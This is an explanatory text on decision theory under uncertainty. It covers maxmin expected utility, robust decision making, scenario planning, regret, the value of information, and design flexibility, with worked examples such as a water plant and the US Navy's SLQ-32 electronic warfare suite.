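In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment about two urns. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but bettors aren't told how many there are of each. A bettor wins $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

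No single probability can account for this. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than black from urn B must think the chance of black from B is below one half. If she would also rather bet on red from A than red from B, she must think the chance of red from B is below one half too. Both can't be true, because the two chances have to add up to one.

A set of probabilities does explain it. Suppose she allows for any chance of black from urn B between 0.4 and 0.6, and assigns a utility of 100 to winning and 0 to losing. The lowest expected utility of a bet on either colour is then 40 for urn B and 50 for urn A.

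Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person chooses in this way if and only if her preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are close to those of ordinary expected-utility theory. The other two replace the independence axiom:

- Certainty-independence: a preference between two acts survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with an act that offers the same lottery in every state. Ordinary independence requires this for a mixture with any act at all.
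- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The axiom of uncertainty aversion allows for hedging. In Ellsberg's example, someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on from urn B has a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. She may reasonably prefer this to a bet on either colour.

For the water plant, suppose the experts agree only on a range for the probability of a flood, and a break-in stays one and a half times as likely as a cyberattack. The table shows each design's lowest expected utility in each of three possible ranges.

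| Range for a flood | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 64.4 | Design 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 50.8 | 57.8 | 65.1 | Design 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 67.2 | Design 1 |

Evidence therefore affects the choice, which it doesn't do under the worst-case rule. If the evaluators narrow the set to one probability for each scenario, the method becomes ordinary expected utility. If they rule nothing out, it becomes the worst-case rule, because they must allow for each design's worst scenario being certain.

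The method can be very cautious even when the experts know a good deal. If they put the probability of a flood between 0.55 and 0.9, Design 3's lowest expected utility is 66.9 and Design 1's is 64.8, so by this method the company should build Design 3. Yet Design 1 is better over most of that range, and at 0.9 it leads by 15 points. The company would give up the chance of that advantage to avoid being 2 points worse off at 0.55. It also needs a reason to start the range at 0.55, because starting it at 0.6 would make Design 1 the choice.

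### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for improving designs as well as choosing among them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as a way of using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Lempert's slides on the method contrast two approaches, using a diagram from *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014). In "predict then act", analysts ask what future conditions will be, then which decision is best, and finally how sensitive that decision is to the conditions. In "agree on decisions", they work in the reverse order. They start with a proposed strategy, use computer models to find the conditions in which it does badly, and look for a revised strategy that does better, which they can then test in the same way.

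The water company might start with Design 3 and simulate thousands of floods, break-ins and cyberattacks. It would find that the design copes well with shallow floods (scoring 85) but fails in deep ones (scoring 25). The engineers then propose mounting the pumps higher. Suppose this raises the score in a deep flood by 40 points, and its cost is equivalent to 2 points in every scenario. The change is worthwhile if the probability of a deep flood is more than 2/40, or 0.05. Two hydrologists who put that probability at 0.1 and 0.3 can therefore both support it.

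The analysts in this example still have to consider probabilities, but only after they know which probability matters and how precisely they need to know it. This helps in a dispute, because people often argue for years about forecasts that would not affect the decision. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) makes the stronger claim that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change.

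But a computer can find a flood deep enough to make any design fail. The company can't correct every weakness, so it has to judge which floods are plausible enough to prepare for and how much damage it can accept. If the directors disagree about these limits, they may also disagree about which design is robust.

### Scenarios as settings for a test

Some analysts object to assigning probabilities to scenarios. Scenario planners, who follow methods developed at Shell, write a few contrasting accounts of the future so that managers can discuss how their plans would perform in each. These accounts don't have to cover every possibility, and Ram (2012), in *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, argues that they are too incomplete for anyone to compare their likelihoods.

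Stewart, French and Rios (2013), in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*, accept that a full expected-utility analysis would in principle deal with the uncertainty. But they argue that it usually requires a joint probability distribution over every measure of performance, which is too hard to obtain for most strategic decisions. People who can't describe all possible futures may still know enough to compare designs within one well-defined future.

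One suggestion is to use four to six scenarios. These should describe outside conditions, not the policies under comparison, and should cover the range of results each policy might have. When people disagree about values, some scenarios can represent the future each group would consider ideal. The number of scenarios multiplied by the number of criteria should not exceed about 30 to 50, a limit based on a conjecture about how many judgements people can manage.

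Evaluators then score each design on every criterion in every scenario. In *Teaching scenario planning*, Wright, Cairns and Goodwin recommend formal scoring because people who judge a strategy as a whole may concentrate on one objective and neglect the rest. In an approach Goodwin and Wright developed, evaluators combine each design's scores into one score per scenario and give the decision-makers a table of the results. The decision-makers then look for a robust design, which often means one whose scores vary little across scenarios.

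Stewart and colleagues show that combining the results for different groups into one score can hide important differences between them. In their example, two towns depend on the same water plant. Under Plan A, both towns lose their water in Scenario 1 and both keep it in Scenario 2. Under Plan B, only the first town has water in Scenario 1 and only the second has it in Scenario 2. If the towns count equally, Plan A scores 0 in Scenario 1 and 100 in Scenario 2, while Plan B scores 50 in both. Plan B looks more robust, but people who care about treating the towns equally may prefer Plan A, and the combined scores leave out how each town fares, which they need to know.

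To keep that information, Stewart and colleagues treat each pairing of a criterion and a scenario as a separate criterion with its own weight. In their invented example, the government of a developing country is choosing which crops to grow. It can keep its present crops, introduce genetically modified varieties of them, or switch to hardier crops that yield less in current conditions. The four scenarios combine two uncertainties, which are whether rainfall becomes lower and more variable and whether modified genes spread to other plants. With three criteria (cost, food production and loss of land) and four scenarios, there are 12 weights to set.

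A decision-maker sets these weights by comparing how important it is to move from the worst policy to the best on each criterion in each scenario. In the example, the modified crops come first with 57.5 points, followed by the present crops with 51.4 and the hardier ones with 47.2. In every scenario, the modified crops are the worst on cost but the best on food production, which has 57 per cent of the total weight.

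### Food security in Trinidad and Tobago

With Gilberto Montibeller and Alec Morton, Ram applied a different version of this approach to a real question: which investment would best secure Trinidad and Tobago's food supply? An agricultural expert compared five options on the quantity of food, its quality and the cost:

- Option A: make farming cheaper for subsistence farmers, through loans, subsidies and technology.
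- Option B: provide basic infrastructure, such as secure land tenure, roads and water.
- Option C: protect good farmland from development.
- Option D: promote agriculture as a career, especially to young people.
- Option E: build very large farms to grow valuable local crops, which the government was already pursuing.

The expert identified five main uncertainties: natural disasters, regulation in supplier countries, the world economy, demand for safe food and the cost of farming inputs. Each had two or three levels, which gave 108 possible combinations. The researchers used 12 of these: the case with all five uncertainties at their best, the case with all five at their worst, and the ten cases that differed from one of these two in a single respect.

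In each scenario, the expert scored the options from 0 to 100 on each criterion and weighted the criteria. No option was best in every scenario. Option D came first in four, Options A and B in three each, Option C in two and Option E in none.

The researchers didn't give the scenarios probabilities or weights. They argued that a combined figure would hide where each option did badly, so they compared the options' regrets instead. Because each scenario had its own scoring scale, they first converted the scores into money. In the most favourable scenario, for example, the options' costs ranged from US$1 million to US$950 million. The weight on cost made this range worth 31.9 points, so one point was worth about US$29.75 million. Option B scored 93 and Option D scored 79.7, which gives Option D a regret of about US$396 million.

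Option E, the government's favoured policy, had some regret in every scenario and the widest spread of regrets, so the researchers concluded that it was not robust. Option B had the narrowest spread. Option D had its largest regret when a severe natural disaster struck and everything else went well, so the researchers suggested adding a disaster plan to it, an improvement that a single combined score would not have revealed.

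Counting how often an option has low regret gives all 12 scenarios equal weight, so the comparison is less neutral about likelihood than it appears. Severe disasters occur in half of the scenarios, and none has exactly two or three of the five uncertainties going badly. The answers also came from one expert, who found the repeated questions inconvenient after about the seventh scenario. Ram and her colleagues acknowledge that their findings are tentative because they come from a single case, and that adding or removing an option may change the regrets.

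### Do weights act like probabilities?

Bayesians hold that a rational person should express uncertainty in probabilities. They can reply that anyone who weights the scenarios and adds up the weighted scores is already using probabilities, whatever she calls them. If the water company refuses to discuss likelihood but gives its three scenarios "importance weights" of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it will choose the same design as it would if those weights were probabilities.

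In the crop example, the decision-maker is asked how important each improvement is, not how likely each scenario is. If she leaves likelihood out of her answers, adding up the scores treats the four scenarios as equally probable, which gives the modified genes an even chance of spreading. But if she thinks that chance is 80 per cent, and that rainfall is equally likely to change or stay the same, she should keep the present crops, because the modified crops come first only when the chance of the genes spreading is below about 63 per cent. If she does allow for likelihood in her answers, she has used probabilities without stating them, so nobody can question them.

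Defenders of the other approach can answer that a weight doesn't have to be a belief, because it also reflects what is at stake. This was true for the two directors who made the same choices despite using different flood probabilities. But such weights don't help when a new forecast arrives.

Some rules don't attach weights to scenarios. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a rule that gives one weight to each design's worst result, another to its second worst, and so on. Designs 1 and 3 have their worst result in a cyberattack, while Design 2 has its worst in a flood. The weight on a flood therefore depends on the design, so it can't be the probability of a flood unless the choice of design affects how likely a flood is.

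The worst-case rule can even lead to a choice that no probabilities would support. Suppose there are two scenarios and three designs:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design P | 90 | 0 |
| Design Q | 0 | 90 |
| Design R | 40 | 40 |

Design R has the highest worst score. But whatever the probabilities, either P or Q has an overall expected utility of at least 45, so R is never the best. The Bayesian can add that tossing a coin to choose between P and Q gives an expected utility of 45 in both scenarios, which is better than R in each. Someone who prefers R has to explain why she objects to the coin toss. She might say that after the toss she will own a design that could score zero. She is then rejecting the use of averages in general, not just probabilities for scenarios.

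The choice of robustness rule may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. In a simulation, Ram compared several of these rules with the choice that would maximise expected utility. The rules lost similar amounts, and she considered the differences too small to matter in practice, although regret needed a large set of scenarios to be accurate.

### When the probabilities are agreed but the measure is not

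Evaluators can accept the same probabilities and still choose different designs. Eisenberg and Alderson (2026) give an example in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, using illustrative data for a local power grid. The grid has a 0.10 probability of a moderate blackout, which leaves 15 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, and a 0.01 probability of a severe one, which leaves 1,000 megawatt-hours unserved. Of two possible designs, one would prevent the moderate blackout and the other the severe one.

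| | Expected unserved energy (MWh) | Probability of losing more than 10 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.5 | 0.11 |
| Prevent the moderate blackout | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| Prevent the severe blackout | 1.5 | 0.10 |

Preventing the severe blackout reduces expected unserved energy much more, but preventing the moderate one reduces the probability of failure much more. Expected unserved energy is the sum of each blackout's probability times its size. The severe blackout contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 megawatt-hours and the moderate one only 0.10 × 15 = 1.5. Both blackouts exceed the threshold of 10 megawatt-hours, so both count equally as failures, and the more frequent one adds more to the probability of failure.

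The conflict depends on the threshold and the size of the blackouts. If the threshold were above 15 megawatt-hours, the moderate blackout would no longer count as a failure, and preventing the severe one would be better on both measures. If the severe blackout left only 100 megawatt-hours unserved, it would contribute just 1 to the expected total, and preventing the moderate one would be better on both measures.

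In a second example, Eisenberg and Alderson reduce the probability of the severe blackout to 0.001 and add a 0.05 probability of losing 20 megawatt-hours. A third design would prevent this new blackout. Three measures now favour three different designs:

| Blackout prevented | Expected unserved energy (MWh) | Probability of losing 20 MWh or more | Worst case (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MWh | 2.0 | 0.051 | 1,000 |
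| 1,000 MWh | 2.5 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 20 MWh | 2.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Eisenberg and Alderson conclude that no single measure reveals all of a system's weaknesses. They also warn that analysts of large systems have to set limits before they begin, such as ignoring events below a certain probability, and may not notice how these limits affect the result. In the second example, ignoring events with a probability of 0.001 or less would remove the severe blackout from the expected total.

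A decision analyst would accept these calculations but ask how bad each blackout is. In the first example, the moderate blackout is ten times as likely as the severe one, so preventing the severe one is better if it would do more than ten times as much harm. The severe blackout is about 67 times as bad when measured by energy, but no worse when measured by the probability of failure. Few people would treat the two as equally bad if the severe one might close hospitals, but a company that pays the same fine for every failure might. Once the company has assigned a utility to the harm from each blackout, it can compare the two designs by expected utility without relying on either engineering measure.

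## How much is lost by building one design for all scenarios?

If the water company could have the best design for whichever scenario occurred, it would have Design 1 in a flood and Design 2 in a break-in or a cyberattack. Its expected utility would be

0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 85 = 83

The best single design, Design 3, gives 66.5. Having to commit to one design in advance therefore costs the company 16.5 points.

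This loss depends on which designs are on the list. If a contractor offered a design that scored 100 in a flood and zero otherwise, the 83 would rise to 88 and the loss to 21.5, even though Design 3 would protect the plant as well as before. The loss measures how much the company could gain by knowing the scenario, so a large loss does not mean that the chosen design is poor.

### Why the loss equals expected regret

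The minimax-regret rule uses only a design's largest regret. A design's expected regret is the sum of all its regrets, each weighted by the probability of its scenario. For Design 3 this is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 16.5, the same as the loss.

To see why, let M(s) be the best score that any design gets in scenario s. Design d's regret there is M(s) − EU(d|s), so its expected regret is

Σ p(s) × [M(s) − EU(d|s)] = Σ p(s) × M(s) − EU(d)

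The first sum on the right is 83 whichever design the company builds. A design's expected utility and expected regret therefore add up to 83, so the design with the highest expected utility has the lowest expected regret.

| | Expected utility | Expected regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 62 | 21 | 83 |
| Design 2 | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| Design 3 | 66.5 | 16.5 | 83 |

Boncompte Pons (2018) credits Klemens Szaniawski with showing in 1967 that the lowest expected regret equals the value of perfect information. Managers who want to keep their average regret low don't need a separate rule, but those who worry about their largest regret may still choose differently.

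The proof requires the scenario probabilities to be the same for every design, so it can fail when attackers adapt to the design. Suppose again that the probability of a flood is 0.37 and that attackers always choose the most harmful attack. They break in against Design 2. No design does better in a break-in, so Design 2 has regret only in a flood, and its expected regret is 0.37 × 40 = 14.8. They launch a cyberattack against Design 3, so its expected regret is 0.37 × 20 + 0.63 × 25 = 23.15. Yet Design 3 has the higher expected utility, 63.7 compared with 62.6. Design 3's regret is misleading because it is calculated as if Design 2 would also have faced a cyberattack, when attackers would have broken in instead.

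### What a forecast is worth

Decision analysts call the 16.5 points the expected value of perfect information about the scenario. Analysts who compare medical treatments also use this measure. *Expected value of perfect information*, a guide to the calculation, starts from the loss when the treatment that is best on average turns out not to be best.

No forecast of the scenario can be worth more than this, because the company must still choose a design from its list, and none scores more than M(s) in scenario s. Its expected utility therefore can't exceed 83. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of information, such as a test of whether Design 1's flood wall would hold. It also assumes that the company maximises expected utility. Under the worst-case rule, knowing the scenario would raise the lowest score by only 10 points, from 60 to 70.

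Now suppose that before the company has to build, a study will predict whether a flood is coming. The study predicts a flood with probability 0.8 if one is coming, and with probability 0.2 if the threat is instead a break-in or a cyberattack.

The probability that a flood is coming and the study predicts it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability of a false alarm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the study predicts a flood, the probability of a flood is therefore 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the company should build Design 1, for an expected utility of 78.8. If the study predicts no flood, the probability of a flood is 0.2, and the company should build Design 2, for an expected utility of 70.8. The two predictions are equally likely, so the expected utility with the study is the average, 74.8. The study is worth 74.8 − 66.5 = 8.3 points, about half the value of perfect information.

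| How often the study is right | Value in points |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 4.2 |
| 80% | 8.3 |
| 90% | 12.4 |
| 100% | 16.5 |

A study that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because Design 3 is still the best whatever it predicts. A perfect flood forecast is worth the full 16.5 points, even though it doesn't distinguish a break-in from a cyberattack, because Design 2 is best against both.

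To value the study, the company must subtract its cost and any loss from waiting for it. If a year's delay would leave the plant unprotected and lose the equivalent of 17 points, no forecast of the scenario could justify the delay.

A warning that misses most threats can still affect a decision. Barclay and colleagues describe a naval commander who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. He would receive a tip-off for 20 per cent of hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of friendly ones. A tip-off raises the probability to 41 per cent, just above the 37 per cent at which he should open fire. Without one, the probability falls to 13 per cent and he should hold his fire, as he would have done anyway.

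In another of their examples, an American commander must choose how ready his forces should be to evacuate civilians from Cyprus, and possibly from Greece and Turkey. The table shows the costs in millions of dollars, including an allowance for the danger to civilians.

| Readiness | All three countries (probability 0.05) | Cyprus only (0.55) | No evacuation (0.40) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
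| High | 176.87 | 5.48 | 4.89 | 13.8 |
| Medium | 233.50 | 2.28 | 0.06 | 13.0 |
| Low | 261.06 | 3.13 | 0 | 14.8 |

His existing intelligence reports reduce the expected cost to $12.26 million, and perfect foresight would reduce it to $10.10 million. Better intelligence could therefore save him at most $2.16 million. The most intensive collection effort would cost about $1.5 million, which is within that limit, but it would save only $100,000.

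Barclay and colleagues also calculate a tighter limit on the value of intelligence. The intelligence officers can observe only activities such as fleet movements, which are an imperfect sign of whether an evacuation will be needed. According to their table, even a perfect report of those activities would save only $280,000. A moderate increase in collection would cost more than that, so the commander can reject it without working out how accurate it would be. Similarly, a water company offered a river gauge should compare its price with the value of knowing the river's level perfectly, not the value of knowing the threat perfectly.

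### Modules fitted later

The company may be able to postpone part of its choice until it knows more. Suppose extra monitoring equipment would raise Design 3's score in a cyberattack from 60 to 80, but cost the equivalent of 5 points in every scenario. Fitting it now would change the expected utility by 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1 point, so it isn't worthwhile.

The company could instead leave space and cabling for the equipment, at a cost of half a point, and fit it only after a warning. Suppose a warning comes in time for 75 per cent of cyberattacks, and a false one comes in 10 per cent of the other cases. The gain is

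0.2 × 0.75 × (20 − 5) − 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 = 1.35

This raises Design 3's expected utility to 67.85. At the same false alarm rate, leaving the space is worthwhile if more than 30 per cent of cyberattacks come with a timely warning.

The US Navy has often added modules to the SLQ-32, the electronic warfare suite that probably came out of the 1970s competition. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles. The ship's SLQ-32 could detect threats but not jam them. According to FAS's *AN/SLQ-32 Electronic Warfare (EW) system*, the Navy then developed a jammer called Sidekick for this type of frigate and had it in service within six months. More recently, the Navy has been turning variant 6 into variant 7 by adding an electronic attack module (JED, 2023).

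Six months is fast for a new jammer, but it was too late for the Stark. A jammer might not have saved the ship anyway, because the crew said, according to GAO, that the suite detected the aircraft but didn't identify the missiles.

Later additions are also much harder if the original designers have not left room for them. GAO's *Review of the Navy's Ship Acquisition Process* (1978) describes extensive changes to the stern of the Navy's new FFG-7 frigates to make room for a helicopter, the equipment for hauling it down and a towed sonar. The Navy was not making these changes on 26 ships already in hand. But leaving room can hide costs. In an earlier review of a Navy frigate programme, GAO found that the designers had reserved space and weight for several items but had no cost estimates for them, so it thought the programme's total cost was understated.

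Repeated additions can make a system hard to maintain. By 1993 the Navy had modified the SLQ-32 more than 4,200 times, at a cost of over $300 million. GAO found that the Navy had lost track of which version was on which ship. Some technicians didn't know which parts to order or how to make repairs, because their manuals and training were out of date. Many of these changes were attempts to correct faults, so not all of the $300 million was spent on flexibility.

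### Designs that can switch modes

If the staff can unplug the remote connection to the water plant's pumps, they can use it during a flood and keep it unplugged the rest of the time so that hackers can't use it. A switchable design needs only a warning early enough to change modes, and such warnings are usually more reliable than forecasts made before construction.

Suppose engineers could build a plant that switched between the protection of Design 1 and that of Design 2, at a cost of 4 points in every scenario. If the staff always chose the right mode, its expected utility would be 83 − 4 = 79. If they always chose the wrong one, the scores would be 46 in a flood, 36 in a break-in and 21 in a cyberattack, for an expected utility of 38. If they are right with probability q in every scenario, the expected utility is

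79q + 38(1 − q) = 38 + 41q

This is higher than Design 3's 66.5 if q is more than about 0.7. The calculation assumes that the switch works and that the staff have time to use it. An intelligent attacker could also try to deceive them, for example by faking a flood alarm so that they reconnect the pumps before a cyberattack.

The Navy developed a console for the SLQ-32 suite that crews can set to launch decoys automatically. With the standard console, the operator has to authorise each launch. Automatic launching saves time when a missile is approaching but increases the risk of launching decoys by mistake. FAS reports that the Navy planned the new console for every ship with the suite but cut the order to about 40, partly because funding fell and partly because a newer decoy system duplicated many of the console's improvements.

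### Different designs for different sites

A company with several plants doesn't have to build the same design at all of them. Suppose it has one plant on a hill, one in a town and one beside a river, with flood probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose also that a break-in is 1.5 times as likely as a cyberattack at each plant. Design 2 is then best for the hill, Design 3 for the town and Design 1 for the riverside. The company already knows where each plant is, so it can use the location to choose a design, as it would use a forecast.

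Each additional design also needs its own drawings, spare parts and training. Suppose their cost is equivalent to losing 2 points per plant for every design after the first.

| Designs used | Average expected utility | After the cost of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Design 3 everywhere | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Designs 1 and 2 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| All three | 72.0 | 68.0 |

Adding a second design gains 4.4 points and adding a third gains only 1.2 more, so the company should stop at two. The best pair doesn't include Design 3, although Design 3 is the best single design. Evaluators who choose the best single design first and then add a second may miss the best pair.

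The US Navy reached a similar conclusion about the five electronic warfare suites it had planned for different classes of ship. According to Hays and colleagues, the evaluation showed that three configurations gave the greatest military worth. The $1.4 million suite that replaced the three most expensive ones cost more than the cheapest of those three, so the Navy did not simply spend less on every ship. Hays and colleagues don't report the scores or the number of ships in each class, so we can't calculate the gain from the change.

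The best number of designs can change as threats and ships change. FAS describes the SLQ-32 as three modular versions deployed in five variants, two of which the Navy added later for aircraft carriers and frigates. The U.S. Navy's *Surface Electronic Warfare Improvement Program (SEWIP)* (2021) reports six variants in service in 2016.

Organisations can also end up with too many designs for poor reasons. In 1987 GAO criticised the US Air Force and Navy for developing separate radar warning receivers, in programmes estimated to cost $500 million and more than $1.3 billion. GAO thought the main obstacle to a shared design was that each service preferred its own. These figures are total programme costs, not the savings from a shared receiver.

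If all the plants face the same probabilities, using different designs doesn't raise the average expected utility. Mixing designs may still be worthwhile if one plant can supply another's customers, because the plants are then less likely to all fail together. In that case, the utility of keeping one plant running depends on what has happened to the others, so evaluators have to score the whole network as a single design.

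### Why a hybrid needs its own score

Engineers may try to combine the best parts of two designs. Averaging the two designs' scores is an unreliable way to estimate the hybrid's, because it rules out any equal mixture that outperforms both. If averaging were correct, there would be little reason to build such a hybrid. For Designs 1 and 2, averaging gives 70 in a flood, 55 in a break-in and 55 in a cyberattack, for an overall expected utility of 62.5.

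The average of the two designs' expected utilities is correct for a coin toss between Designs 1 and 2, because expected utility is a probability-weighted average. But a hybrid is a different physical system, and its performance depends on how its parts work together. Suppose a system's effectiveness in a scenario is its detection score multiplied by its response score, divided by 100. If one parent design scores 80 for detection and 40 for response, and the other scores 40 and 80, both have an effectiveness of 32.

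| Hybrid | Detection | Response | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best part of each parent | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Halfway between the parents | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Worst part of each parent | 40 | 40 | 16 |

None of these hybrids has an effectiveness of 32. The first may also be impossible to build within the budget, and its parts may interfere with one another in ways that evaluators could not predict from either parent's scores. FAS reports that noise from the SLQ-32's jamming transmitters leaked into its own receivers and impaired both detection and jamming. On one class of cruiser, the Navy moved the decoy launchers out of an area of hazardous radiation, which made the interference worse. In 1996 engineers returned the noise to normal on one of these cruisers, the USS Cowpens, by installing a barrier of absorbent material. Another part of the ship had affected the suite's performance, so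 even a score for the complete suite could be wrong unless evaluators knew where the Navy would install it.
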